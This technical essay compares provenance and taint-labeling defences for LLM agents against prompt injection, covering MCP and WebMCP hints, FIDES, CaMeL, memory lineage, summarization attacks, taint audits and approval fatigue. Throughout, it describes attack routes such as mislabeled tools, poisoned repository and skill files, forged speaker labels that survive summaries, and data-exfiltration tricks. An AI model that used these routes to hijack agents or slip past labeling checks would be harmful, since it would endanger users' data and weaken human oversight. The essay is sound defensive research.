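During the original review of annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use information it could not trust. A hostile server can label a tool read-only and then have it delete files. Another participant, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore all annotations from untrusted servers, even a tool's title. As a compromise, the specification defines every annotation as a hint, which clients must treat as untrusted unless it comes from a trusted server.

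This objection is less serious because MCP's four risk hints have cautious defaults, so an author who departs from a default is always asking the client to take fewer precautions. A client can therefore ignore hints from a server it doesn't know and use the defaults, which is less convenient but no less secure. The danger comes from clients that accept a hint to take fewer precautions, or that take fewer precautions when there is no hint.

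An honest server can mislead a client too, because a tool with a closed domain can still return untrusted text. A developer could reasonably set `openWorldHint` to false for a memory tool that reads only the agent's own notes, but a stranger's issue may have influenced those notes. The meaning of "external" also depends on where the server runs, as the blog acknowledges. It might mean anything outside the company's network or anything outside the user's machine, but the developer has to choose a single value for all installations.

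Annotations on individual tools also can't show how tools behave together. The blog uses Willison's "lethal trifecta", the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate with outsiders. Each capability may come from a different server. In one demonstration, researchers combined a malicious calendar event, a calendar server and a tool for running code. Only the client has access to the whole session, so it has to keep the combined label and apply the rule.

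### SEP-1913 and labels on results

Developers propose changes to MCP through Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs), and the one most relevant to provenance is SEP-1913, on trust and sensitivity annotations. Authors from GitHub and OpenAI wrote it after running into gaps while using MCP in production. In March 2026 it was a draft, meaning it had a sponsor and was under informal review. Model Context Protocol's *Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs)*, an index whose newest entry dates from 27 April 2026, lists 36 accepted or final proposals, and SEP-1913 is not among them. So until at least that spring, MCP had no standard way to carry trust labels.

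Such a standard is hard to write, partly because current annotations describe a tool before anyone calls it, but provenance often varies between results. For example, `read_issue` may return a maintainer's report in one call and a stranger's in the next, and a single annotation on the tool has to cover both. An interest group with members from Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies is considering whether annotations should also appear on responses.

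The other difficulty is enforcement. The blog proposes asking whether each new annotation is a hint or a contract. If an annotation is useful only when it is true, it is a contract and belongs in a part of the system that can enforce it. By this test, a trust label that decides whether `write_file` may run is a contract. A standard could define how to write the label, but the client would still need its own reasons to believe the server that sent it.

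Microsoft and GitHub have meanwhile put labels in MCP's existing general-purpose metadata field, `_meta`. A label can apply to a whole result or to one part of it. Parts without their own label inherit the label of whatever contains them, so if GitHub's server labels an issue as untrusted, its title is untrusted too. This would prevent the mistake in the first triage example, where somebody labeled issue bodies but not titles.

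GitHub's labels and the checks on them are both off by default. Its server sends labels only if the user's configuration includes a header requesting them, and its command-line assistant checks them only if the user sets the `FIDES_IFC` flag. pkg.go.dev's *ifc* (2026) describes the part of the server code that defines the labels and notes that the enforcement engine is a separate service. Turning on only the header would therefore add accurate labels that nothing checks.

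Other MCP servers send no such labels. For them, Microsoft offers an experimental gateway that sits between the client and the server and adds labels to results. Somebody has to configure it for each tool by describing the output format, writing a function that works out the labels, and writing or choosing a policy. Like per-call sanitization, this relies on developers remembering to do it whenever they add a tool, but the configuration is in one place that a reviewer can inspect.

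### WebMCP's warning label

WebMCP lets a website offer tools to an agent in the visitor's browser. Chrome for Developers (2026) advises sites to consider adding `untrustedContentHint` to any tool that returns text from users or other outside sources, such as a shop's tool for reading customer reviews. The hint signals that the agent should examine the result more carefully.

Under MCP's `openWorldHint`, a client should assume that a tool interacts with outside entities unless the server specifies otherwise. WebMCP has the opposite default, so a site has to flag outside content itself. If a shop's developer forgets to add the hint to a tool that returns customer reviews, the agent receives customers' text with no sign that the shop didn't write it.

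An agent can safely trust the WebMCP hint whoever sends it, because the hint can only make the agent more cautious. A missing hint is a problem because it could mean that the site wrote the text itself, that a developer forgot the hint, or that a hostile site left it out deliberately. An agent that treats all three cases alike has to treat every tool as untrusted, which makes the hint redundant.

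Chrome's designers chose a stricter default for a different risk. Other websites can't see or use a site's tools unless the site names those websites in a list called `exposedTo`. If the site forgets to list a legitimate partner, that partner is blocked and will presumably complain, whereas a missing `untrustedContentHint` is likely to go unnoticed.

### The defaults side by side

The table compares these systems with OpenClaw, where each tool calls a wrapper itself. For Agent Framework, it lists the defaults stated in the documentation and the more likely reading of the documentation's worked example. "Escape hatch" means the setting or action that relaxes the protection.

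| System | Attached by default? | Label when none is given | Sink with no declared rule | Escape hatch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Framework without FIDES | No labeling | None | Runs without approval | None needed |
| Agent Framework with FIDES | No, the developer adds `SecureAgentConfig` | Untrusted and public, or inherited from the inputs | Probably runs | `allow_untrusted_tools`, `default_integrity`, `inspect_variable` |
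| GitHub's MCP server and command-line assistant | No, the user sets a header and a flag | Not documented for other servers | Built-in rules cover selected tools only | The user's approval |
| MCP annotations | The protocol defines them, but clients choose whether to act on them | Open-world, so possibly untrusted | Assumed destructive, but the client decides | `readOnlyHint: true`, `destructiveHint: false`, `openWorldHint: false` |
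| WebMCP | No, the site adds the hint | None | The agent decides | Leaving out `untrustedContentHint` |
| OpenClaw | Only in code that calls the wrapper | None | No check reads the web tools' trust label | `allowUnsafeExternalContent`, for email and webhooks |

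## Which paths does each design leave uncovered?

A default protects only the text that passes through the place where the framework applies it, so comparing designs means following one agent's inputs through each of them. The triage agent can receive outside text in at least twelve ways. The table compares four designs:

- Per-call wrapping, as in OpenClaw.
- Label middleware with an untrusted default. This is Microsoft's FIDES, assuming that a developer has attached it and that the stricter of its documented defaults applies.
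- A dual-model interpreter, as in CaMeL.
- Typed sinks. In this hypothetical framework, a single function adds text to the model's context and labels every plain string untrusted. The conversation carries a run-time label, and every tool has to declare which labels it accepts.

"Covered" means the framework wraps, labels or hides the text without anyone doing anything for that source. "If configured" means someone first has to write a call, a declaration or a rule. "Uncovered" means the design has no suitable place for the protection.

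| Path | Per-call wrapping | Label middleware | Dual-model interpreter | Typed sinks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web fetch | If configured (D) | Covered (D) | Covered (D) | Covered |
| Search result | If configured (D) | Covered (D) | Covered (D) | Covered |
| Shell output | If configured (D) | Covered (D) | Covered (D) | Covered |
| Error text | If configured (D) | If configured | If configured | Covered |
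| Image | If configured (D) | If configured | Covered (D) | If configured |
| Repository file | If configured | If configured (D) | If configured | If configured |
| Tool description | Uncovered | Uncovered (D) | Uncovered | If configured |
| Skill file | Uncovered (D) | If configured | If configured | If configured |
| Scheduled job | If configured (D) | If configured (D) | If configured | If configured |
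| Message from another agent | If configured (D) | If configured | If configured (D) | If configured |
| Stored memory | If configured | If configured (D) | If configured | Covered |
| Summary of earlier context | Uncovered (D) | If configured | If configured | Covered |

The 21 entries marked (D) are based on a documented case or on a system's own description. The other 27 are inferred from how each design works. They include the whole column for typed sinks, so the design with the best marks has the weakest evidence. All the marks concern integrity, not confidentiality. For example, a memory may still count as untrusted when the agent reads it back but have lost the list of people allowed to see it.

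### Tool results, errors and images

Web pages, search results and shell output usually reach the model as tool results. OpenClaw wrapped fetched pages but missed shell output and the results from one search provider. Middleware can label every tool result in one place, and CaMeL's interpreter keeps all tool results from the planner. Under typed sinks, a plain string returned by a tool can't count as trusted. But if the model provider runs the search on its own servers, the results may enter the conversation without passing through the framework, in which case none of these protections applies.

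When a tool fails, it typically raises an exception, and separate code turns the exception into a message for the model, so middleware that labels only successful results would miss that message. An interpreter has the same problem if it sends errors to the planner so that the planner can repair its program, because an error can quote the text that caused it. The typed function would still label an error message untrusted, because the message is a plain string.

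A developer can put markers around an image, although OpenClaw did not in Imperva's test. Middleware can label an image that a tool returns, but an image in the user's message may count as the user's own. The version of CaMeL for computer screens gives screenshots to a quarantined vision model. A typed framework would need a labeled type for images as well as text.

### Text that arrives before the first tool call

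The model has to read tool descriptions before it can choose a tool, and Costa and colleagues assume that these descriptions are trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for tools the developer wrote but less safe for another company's MCP server, which supplies its own descriptions. Wrapping the descriptions in a warning would make the tools hard to use, and CaMeL's planner needs the descriptions to write its program. As a partial remedy, types could restrict the function that registers a tool to descriptions that are constants in the developer's code or that somebody has reviewed.

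*PhantomSkill* (2026) describes how agents load skills in two stages. The prompt at first contains only a skill's name and short description, and the agent can then fetch the full instructions through tool calls. Middleware would label the instructions untrusted but could miss the description. Even with a correct label, someone has to endorse the skill before the agent can follow it.

Default labeling of tool results can also miss repository files that load with the agent's opening instructions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) lists the places where a coding agent picks up text from its working folder, and treats all of them as untrusted. One is `AGENTS.md`, a repository instruction file that the agent loads automatically. The triage agent might receive this file in its opening instructions and most others as tool results, so the default would not label it.

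Scheduled jobs, like users, supply an agent's opening text. The FIDES loop labels opening messages trusted and public unless the developer chooses otherwise, and CaMeL's planner treats the opening request as the user's. Types don't distinguish the job's text from the user's, because both start as plain strings. Some function has to mark the user's text trusted, and if the scheduler calls the same function, the job's text becomes trusted too.

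Designs also differ in how they handle messages from other agents. OpenClaw adds a note to them, and the multi-agent version of CaMeL separates the instruction from the data. In other designs, the label depends on whether the message arrives as a tool result or as a request. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) puts messages from agents outside the operator's control in the same category as fetched web pages.

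### A repository file that an outsider wrote

In the triage example, Microsoft labels the password file trusted and private when `read_file` returns it. The trusted label does no harm there because the agent's context is already untrusted from reading a stranger's issue.

Suppose a user starts a new session and asks the agent to update the build script according to the repository's setup guide. An outside contributor wrote one paragraph of that guide, and a maintainer merged it months ago. If `read_file` is designed to label every file trusted, the context stays trusted, and the checks, also working as designed, allow `write_file` to run no matter what instructions that paragraph contains.

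The untrusted default can't prevent this, because a developer has overridden it. The developer had a good reason, since an agent that distrusted every file couldn't edit code after reading one. The maintainer's merge was also a kind of endorsement, but documentation reviewers check whether the text will help human readers and may not consider how an agent would treat it.

Documentation from outside packages gets even less scrutiny. Dabirsiaghi (2026) points out in *Compaction Laundering* that security tools examine a package's code, but no tool reads its documentation. A more careful rule would trust only files that no one but maintainers can change.

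### Labels lost in storage

The formal FIDES loop labels everything a tool writes. In the experiments, however, Costa and colleagues used a wrapper function around each tool to attach labels when the tool read data. A note that the agent saved after reading a stranger's issue would therefore get whatever label the wrapper gave to notes. Ouyang and Hou object that FIDES doesn't keep labels when a model turns what it has read into a new memory, which is a fair criticism of the tested software but not of the formal loop.

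A lost provenance label can't be reliably reconstructed from the text. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) explains that a sentence in an agent's memory may be a fact from a web page, the user's preference or the model's own guess, and its wording may not show which. The program therefore has to record the origin when it saves the sentence and keep that record through every later summary.

A digital signature proves that the agent wrote a memory entry, but not what the agent had read beforehand. MemLineage signs each entry and also records its parents, the earlier entries that influenced it. Each link to a parent has a weight between 0 and 1 for the strength of the influence. If a chain of strong links leads from an entry back to outside text, the entry counts as untrusted, and the program refuses sensitive actions that rely on it.

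Repeated summarizing can remove a label if the threshold for a strong link is too high. In one simulation, the estimated influence is 0.9 after the first summary and is multiplied by 0.7 with each further summary, so by the fifth it is 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. A threshold of 0.30 is low enough for one summary but would lose the label at the fifth, so the paper recommends 0.10 or less for chains of that length. A lower threshold preserves more labels but also labels entries that outside text barely affected.

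Ouyang and Hou tested three kinds of memory attack with scripted attackers and no live model. Signatures alone stopped one kind, and MemLineage stopped all three. With a live model and a deliberately vulnerable setup, attacks succeeded in all six banking tests without MemLineage and in none with it. These results show that the mechanism works when the weights are good enough, but six tests give little evidence of how often the weights will be good enough.

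*PerMIT* (2026) does not use estimated weights. Its stored blocks of text never change, and untrusted text can gain a trusted label only if the program displays it and the user confirms it. The program then copies exactly what it displayed into a new trusted block and leaves the original untrusted.

Like saved notes, saved conversations need protection. Microsoft warns that restoring a session from an untrusted source amounts to accepting untrusted input, because an attacker who controls the storage could change the roles of messages. Tamper-evident storage would reveal such a change but, as *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* notes, not whether an unchanged entry is harmful.

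### Summaries that change who said what

When a long-running agent fills its context window, it has a model summarize the conversation, discards the original and continues from the summary. Dabirsiaghi tested the code and prompts that nine open-source coding agents use for this step.

Before summarizing a conversation, five of the nine frameworks (pi, opencode, Cline, Aider and OpenHands) join it into one string and label each speaker in ordinary text. Outside text that imitates such a label can end up in the summary as the user's own instruction, which happened in 87% to 100% of tests. It never happened with the other four (Codex, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Continue), which pass each message's role to the summarizing model in a separate field.

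Agents ran the attacker's command nearly every time after short conversations, but only about 20% to 40% of the time when the context window was full. In a live test, pi ran the command about 50% of the time, and never in otherwise identical sessions without the planted line. Most of these tests used an agent with no approval step or sandbox, so they measure the model's behavior, not what a well-configured product would allow.

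Escaping can help here, which is unusual for agents, because the marks that separate speakers have a fixed format. A program can escape imitations of those marks in outside text, much as Django escapes `<`. This keeps the record of who spoke accurate, but a model may still follow instructions in a passage labeled as coming from a web page.

Dabirsiaghi also tested a check that compares everything the summary attributes to the user with the user's real messages. It caught 77% of the false attributions and wrongly demoted 2% of the legitimate content. A warning in the summarizing prompt stopped only 13% to 25%.

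Under label middleware, a summary should get the join of the labels of everything it summarizes, but a developer has to make sure the summarizing code does this. CaMeL's planner has little outside text to summarize, unless the program adds its answers to the planner's history as ordinary text. Typed sinks would label the whole summary untrusted because a model's output is a plain string. This is safe, but it also makes the user's earlier instructions untrusted.

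### What a shell command moves

Middleware can label the text that a shell command returns, but the command may have other effects, such as writing files. Suppose the triage agent runs a script that downloads a page, saves it as `docs/notes.md`, and prints only "done". The middleware labels that output untrusted, but in the next session `read_file` opens the notes and labels them trusted, like any other repository file. A command can also copy a private file into a public folder without the file's contents appearing in a tool result.

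In theory, FIDES covers this case because it gives everything a tool may have written the same label as the tool's result. The developer can list what `read_issue` reads and writes, but a shell command may read or write any file it can reach. Applying the rule as stated would therefore make every writable file untrusted after one command in an untrusted context.

A sandbox makes the rule usable by limiting what the command can reach. In its default mode, Codex lets commands write to the project folder but blocks their network access, according to Dabirsiaghi. A framework could go further by giving each command a temporary folder and labeling everything in it untrusted. *ActPlane* (2026) proposes enforcing an agent's policies in the operating system, where programs started by a shell command open files and network connections. CaMeL and typed sinks need similar support, because neither an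 interpreter nor a compiler can follow data through an outside program.

### Influence without copied text

In an implicit flow, outside text changes what an agent does even though none of that text appears in the action. For example, an issue filed by a stranger might say that the project has moved to a new release process, and the agent might then call `write_file` with contents it composed itself. A tracker that only looks for the stranger's words in the arguments would not detect the issue's influence on the call.

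FIDES blocks this simple case, because the conversation's untrusted label also covers the model's choice of tool.

The harder cases arise when the conversation stays trusted. In one AgentDojo task, the user asks the agent to change a password if there has been a suspicious transaction. Costa and colleagues report that the agent saw only the dates and amounts, which they had labeled trusted, while FIDES hid the transaction's subject. The agent judged a large amount suspicious and changed the password, which broke no rule. But an outsider who makes a payment chooses its amount, so they could trigger the same action by choosing a large one.

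The structure of a result can also influence the planner. If FIDES hides the title and body of each issue but shows the planner a list of variable names, the planner can still count them, and anyone can change that count by filing 50 issues. A developer can reduce this influence by labeling counts and amounts untrusted wherever outsiders control them, but this blocks more work. An interpreter also has to label the result of every branch that depends on outside data, and CaMeL's interpreter does this imperfectly.

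### NeuroTaint's audit of finished runs

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, a tool built to find flows that simpler trackers miss. It examines the log of a finished run and reports which source influenced which sink, but it doesn't block anything.

NeuroTaint first builds a graph of tool calls and memory operations. It saves labels with stored data and restores them when the agent reads the data again, so the graph can connect sessions that are days apart. For each sink, it then looks for copied content in four ways:

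1. It searches the arguments for a unique marker that it added to the source.
2. It measures how much of the wording they share.
3. It compares their meanings using a language model's numerical representations of the text.
4. It repeats that comparison with small pieces of the source, in case one harmful sentence sits in a long page.

If none of these finds a match, NeuroTaint looks for influence by replacing the source's text with something neutral, such as "No relevant information found", and asking a model whether the agent would still have made the same call. The model predicts the answer and rates its own confidence in that prediction.

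The researchers also created TaintBench, a set of 400 scenarios in 20 agent frameworks. Outside data influences the sink in half of the scenarios. NeuroTaint found 93.5% of these flows, and 92.1% of its alarms were correct. A baseline named after FIDES found 54.0% of the flows, and 50.5% of its alarms were correct. The table shows how many scenarios each system flagged in the most relevant groups.

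| Scenario | Total | NeuroTaint | FIDES baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence on a decision without copied text | 40 | 37 | 17 |
| Flow between sessions or agents | 30 | 28 | 5 |
| Source counted as trusted or left unlabeled | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Meaning preserved through several rewrites | 42 | 35 | 31 |
| No flow, though a source and a sink both appear | 140 | 1 | 94 |
| No flow, but the source and sink concern similar subjects | 14 | 14 | 9 |

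These results support keeping provenance with stored data, but they are poor evidence about FIDES itself. The baseline flags a scenario when it detects a path from a listed source to a listed sink. It flagged 54% of the scenarios that had a flow and 53% of those that didn't, so it barely distinguished the two. It also flagged nothing in four of the 20 frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may mean it wasn't connected to them properly.

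Cai and colleagues write that this kind of tracking can't detect a poisoned search result that redirects the agent to another tool. That may be true of their baseline, but the original FIDES would label the redirected call untrusted. The two systems also have different purposes. A policy that blocks a harmless call after an untrusted search makes the agent less useful, while an auditor that reports a flow that doesn't exist makes an error.

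NeuroTaint raised a false alarm in every scenario where the source and sink were only similar in subject, and it doesn't handle attacks hidden in images. It added an average of 0.25 seconds per run, which is short enough for routine checks. The same researchers designed both the tool and the benchmark, so an independent test would be valuable. *From Agent Traces to Trust* found no benchmark in its catalogue that tests the complete chain from source to outcome.

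### Who enforces the policy, the model or the code?

Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026), in *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, question defences that rely on a model's judgement. They examined an elaborate prompt that tells the model to check a person's identity and obtain consent before sharing private data. The model can follow these steps only if it recognizes that a request is for private data, so an attacker can succeed by making the request look like ordinary shared work. Three new attacks of this kind exposed 43.8% to 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9% to 3.0% for older attacks.

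FlowSeal intercepts every tool call that writes or shares data, regardless of how the model interprets the call. In its developers' tests, it reduced leaks to between 0% and 3.3%. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks with FlowSeal and 75.9% with the best prompt-based defence.

The general argument is sound, but the paper is wrong to apply it to FIDES. It states that all of FIDES's enforcement is "performed by the LLM backend", though Shim and colleagues did not test FIDES. In Costa and colleagues' published algorithm, ordinary code checks the policy after the model requests a call and before the tool runs. Microsoft describes the same order for its middleware. The model determines what to request and when to reveal a variable, but not whether a request passes the check.

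FlowSeal also relies on a model's judgement. When private data might be going to an unknown recipient, a separate model compares the proposed message with the protected records and outputs "safe" or "blocked". It is never given the attacker's conversation, which makes it harder to mislead, but the paper's proof of confidentiality explicitly excludes that model's mistakes.

One of the three attacks also involves an implicit flow. The agent reveals which entries in a shared list are true by deleting the false ones, without writing anything private. FIDES could block the deletions, because the model chose them after reading private data, but only if a developer had recognized that deleting an entry can disclose information and had given the deletion tool a rule.

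### Endorsements that cover too much

An endorsement can be right when someone makes it and still leave a gap if it applies to more text, more actions or a longer period than that person intended. For example, when a data owner agrees to share particular records with someone, FlowSeal's rules move that recipient to a trusted group, and messages to members of that group are always permitted. A developer who implemented these rules literally would turn consent to share those records into consent to share everything.

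Approvals given in ordinary language are especially risky. The forged instructions in Dabirsiaghi's tests claimed that the user had already approved an action, and some agents accepted the claim because their only record of approvals was the conversation. A framework should instead store each approval in its own data, with the exact text or call it covers and an expiry date. PerMIT does part of this by copying exactly what the user saw.

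The approval request has to give the user enough information to make a real decision. Microsoft admits that approvals in its middleware are coarse: they name the blocked tool but don't show the user everything that led to the label. Microsoft's *information flow control moving toward secure autonomous agents* suggests highlighting where the untrusted data came from. For the triage agent, "Allow `write_file`?" is much less useful than "Allow changes to the build script, based on an issue filed by a new account?"

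A quarantined model's restricted answers need similar care. Endorsing even a yes-or-no answer is too permissive if the question is whether a maintainer approved a release.

### An audit with harmless markers

A team can find many of these gaps without writing an attack by sending a unique, harmless string through every source and checking which label the string has when it reaches the model and each sink. NeuroTaint's marker search uses the same idea, and it found all 15 flows in TaintBench that depended on an exact copy of a marker. NeuroTaint can't add markers to a live page that somebody else controls, but a team can use its own page for the test.

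The list of sources should start with the twelve paths above and then divide each into individual fields. For example, an issue's title, body, author name and any attached files each need their own marker. OpenClaw's developers missed channel metadata and file paths because these didn't look like places for instructions.

The test should replace the language model with a short script that requests chosen tool calls. A real model might decline to call `write_file`, and the test would then pass even if the label was missing. In outline, the test looks like this:

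```
for source in audited_sources:
    marker = "audit-" + new_random_id()
    source.plant(marker)
    run = start_agent(scripted_model, source)
    assert run.label_at_model(marker) == "untrusted"
    for sink in all_sinks:
        assert run.request(sink, marker) == expected[sink]
        assert run.request(sink, "no marker") == expected[sink]

assert registered_sources() == audited_sources
```

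The framework should refuse `write_file` but may run a tool that only reads public issues. The request without the marker tests whether the context's label affects the decision even when the arguments contain no outside text. If a design hides text in variables, the test has to check the variable's label and then try the sinks again after revealing the text.

The team should repeat the test after saving and reloading the session, after summarizing the conversation, and after passing the text to another agent. Including the original test, there are four situations, which with 12 sources and three sinks make 144 combinations. No language model is involved, so running them after every change takes little compute. A trusted marker is also worth including, because a framework that labels everything untrusted would pass all the other label checks.

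The last line of the test fails the build if someone registers a tool without adding it to the audit. The test can't detect text that enters the context without registration, so the team also needs a rule that only one module may add messages to the context or call the model provider's library. A source code search can enforce this rule, much as Google's compiler checks reject code that writes directly to a web page.

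A marker only tracks copied text, so it disappears if a real model paraphrases the text, and it can't show whether a number in the outside text influenced a decision. For those cases, the team can run a real agent several times with the outside text and several times with a neutral replacement, then compare the tool calls. The repeated runs are needed because models vary from run to run, so a difference between two single runs means little.

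## What does default-on labeling cost, and do developers keep it on?

The main drawback of default-on labeling is over-tainting, also called label creep, in which an untrusted label spreads to actions that have nothing to do with the untrusted text. The framework then blocks harmless work or asks the user to approve it. People who see too many of these requests may approve them without reading them, or turn the protection off.

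### One untrusted page in a ten-step session

Suppose a maintainer asks the triage agent to prepare a release. Only maintainers can edit the repository's files, so the files count as trusted, but the agent also has to read a public forum thread. `write_file` needs the user's approval whenever its label is untrusted.

| Step | What the agent does | One label for the whole context | One label per variable |
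|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reads the release checklist | Runs | Runs |
| 2 | Downloads a forum thread about a build error | Runs | Runs |
| 3 | Writes the version number the user gave | Needs approval | Runs |
| 4 | Corrects a typo the user pointed out | Needs approval | Runs |
| 5 | Copies the thread's workaround into the troubleshooting guide | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 6 | Updates the copyright year | Needs approval | Runs |
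| 7 | Adds the release date to the changelog | Needs approval | Runs |
| 8 | Turns off a build option if the thread blames it for the error | Needs approval | Needs approval |
| 9 | Removes a setting that the checklist lists as obsolete | Needs approval | Runs |
| 10 | Adds the user's announcement to the front page | Needs approval | Runs |

All eight writes need approval if the whole context shares one label, but only two do if each variable has its own. Those two are step 5, which copies text from the thread, and step 8, which happens only if the thread contains a certain answer. The other six writes do what the user or the checklist had already specified.

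*SPA* (2026) gives a rule for the second count. If a step uses the variables x₁ to xₙ, its label is

pc ⊔ label(x₁) ⊔ … ⊔ label(xₙ)

where pc is the label of the context in which the step runs. In step 8, the new setting is harmless in itself, but pc is untrusted because the thread determines whether the agent writes it.

The lower count holds only while the planner hasn't read the thread. If it opens the variable at step 2, all eight writes need approval again. An agent with a single label would also need only two approvals if it finished the six unrelated writes before downloading the thread.

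### Passing on only the labels that mattered

*Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models* (Siddiqui, Gaonkar et al., 2024) proposes giving a model's output only the labels of the inputs that influenced it. In one example, an agent searches for the population of New York City and gets one trusted result and one untrusted result. The trusted result is enough to answer the question, so the answer need not be labeled untrusted.

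Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes an answer, *y*, from all the documents, *C*.
2. The program removes the documents whose labels are too restrictive, which leaves a smaller set, *C′*. It then measures how well the model would have predicted *y* from *C′* alone.
3. If the prediction is nearly as good, the program discards *y* and has the model write a new answer from *C′*.
4. The new answer gets the combined label of the documents in *C′*.

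"Nearly as good" means U(*y* | *C*) − U(*y* | *C′*) ≤ λ. U is the negative of perplexity, a standard measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, and λ is a tolerance the developer chooses.

The researchers wrote 40 short agent conversations, 20 of which had an unnecessarily strict label. Their method relaxed the label in 17 of the 20 with a small Llama 2 model and in 19 with a larger one. Asking the model which documents it had used worked in 9 of the 20 with the small model and in 16 with the larger one. On a harder set of questions about news articles, the small model relaxed 57% of the labels that could be relaxed. In 23% of the cases where it relaxed a label, it dropped a source that the correct answer needed.

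Those mistakes make answers worse but don't let untrusted text through, because the model writes the final answer without the removed documents. The method gives up non-interference, however, because the untrusted documents still help determine which answer the program returns. With secret documents, simply releasing a public answer can reveal that the secret made little difference. An attacker can also add distracting text that keeps the label strict, which Siddiqui and colleagues call a degradation-of-service attack. The method also needs extra model calls, though few when there are only two possible labels. Costa and colleagues note that FIDES could accommodate the method, but they left it out for simplicity.

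A later paper, *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026), tries to measure influence directly by estimating how far a small change to one passage would move the model's output. In its example, a job applicant's CV contains a planted instruction to recommend the applicant at a salary of $200,000. The instruction contributes an estimated 82 bits to the recommendation, compared with 27 from the employer's own criteria. The proof checker Lean has verified the paper's guarantee, but the guarantee covers only small changes around one particular prompt, not the replacement of a whole passage.

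This approach understates influence when the model is confident. *Sightline* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows that such measures shrink in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability of the chosen output. If the model is 99% sure of a "yes", the measured influence of an untrusted sentence is close to zero, even if that sentence alone determined the answer.

Sightline instead uses attention, the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text, to identify which inputs the output used. It learns to do this from labeled examples, and a developer sets the share of true influences it may miss. In an AgentDojo test with that share set at 5%, Sightline removed half of the unnecessary labels, and none of the 34 calls that carried out an attack got past a policy like FIDES's.

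Sightline gives up more protection than Siddiqui's method because it keeps the original output. If it wrongly decides that a page had no influence, it removes the page's label while the page's effect remains. If a session contains 20 true influences and the tracker independently misses each with 5% probability, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The 5% limit is also an average over calls similar to those used for calibration. An attacker can look for unusual text, and Xu and colleagues themselves prove that a passage the model barely attends to can decide the output.

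They also found that over-tainting is modest in ordinary programs that call a model. In code from 2,103 groups of related repositories, only 12% to 14% of the inputs had no effect on the output. Programmers who write a prompt usually include what the model needs. An agent's history is likely to contain more unused material, because it keeps old tool results even when the next step doesn't need them.

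### Screening before each tool call

*RTBAS* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, 2025) decides what is relevant before the model acts. Either a second model or a small classifier that uses attention scores picks out the parts of the history that the next step needs. The program joins the labels of those parts and hides everything with a label more restrictive than the joined one. The agent's model then uses what remains to request a tool call, and the program asks the user only if the joined label breaks that tool's rule.

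In the release session, the screener should classify the forum thread as unnecessary for the typo correction in step 4. RTBAS would then hide the thread for that step, and the write would run without a prompt. If the screener wrongly hid the thread in step 5, the agent couldn't copy the workaround, but no untrusted text would get through.

RTBAS stopped every AgentDojo attack that violated its policy. Without an attack, the agent completed 7% to 10% fewer tasks than an undefended one, depending on the screener. It did much worse in the Slack tasks, completing 33% with one screener and 22% with the other, because many of them require the agent to act on website content. Users could not approve blocked calls in this test, and allowing them to do so might have recovered some of the lost tasks. Average running time in the banking tasks rose from 4.4 seconds to between 8.7 and 9.7 seconds, and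 the price roughly doubled.

In a separate test of 37 tasks involving private data, asking the user before every call produced unnecessary prompts in 11 tasks, while RTBAS produced them in three or six, depending on the screener. In four tasks, RTBAS hid private data when it should have asked the user for permission to use the data.

Like permissive propagation, RTBAS keeps hidden text out of the model's next output but does not guarantee strict non-interference, because the screener reads the untrusted text when choosing what to hide. A more practical concern is that Zhong and colleagues treat unlabeled parts of the history as trusted and public, so a forgotten label removes the protection. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest giving unlabeled documents the most restrictive label instead.

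FlowSeal, the system by Shim and colleagues, keeps all the cautious labels and uses them to choose which private records to give its checking model. The model can then detect when an outgoing message paraphrases one of those records.

Few users have encountered screening based on labels. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that risk-adaptive screening was the only approach claimed to offer both high security and little fatigue, and that no production system had adopted it.

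### Labels that expire

A simpler idea is to let a label lapse after one message or task. In Microsoft's middleware, an untrusted issue taints the rest of the run unless the developer removes the issue from the context. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to one message and labels that decay when the agent summarizes its history, but has not announced either.

*AgentLoupe* (2026) describes a monitoring tool that already limits labels in a similar way. Each independent prompt starts a new chain of causes instead of continuing the previous one. Labels can still pass between chains through files, so a session that loads a poisoned `AGENTS.md` inherits that file's label.

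Letting a label expire is safe only if the labeled text is removed too. If the label expires when the user moves on to another task but the forum thread stays in the conversation, the model can still follow an instruction in the thread, and the basic guarantee of taint tracking is lost. The framework would also have to remove the model's replies and plans that drew on the thread. Starting a new session for unrelated work has the same benefit without this problem, provided that no unlabeled memory carries over.

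### Do people read approval prompts?

Approval fatigue means people pay less attention to each request as the number of requests grows. Anthropic saw it within weeks of releasing Claude Code, a coding agent that originally asked before every file change, shell command and network request. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of the prompts, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

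Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A controlled experiment provides better evidence. Anthropic had 1,053 paid testers use the agent and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic published the result to support a new product feature. Still, the decline within sessions is consistent with fatigue.

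Some label checks ask the user whether to allow an action instead of blocking it. The Prudentia experiments, for instance, assumed that a person would refuse every action an attacker had caused. If real users refuse only one in seven of them, approvals provide much less protection than those results suggest.

Other studies support this. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 and uninformative prompts to 31. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver rather than growing trust.

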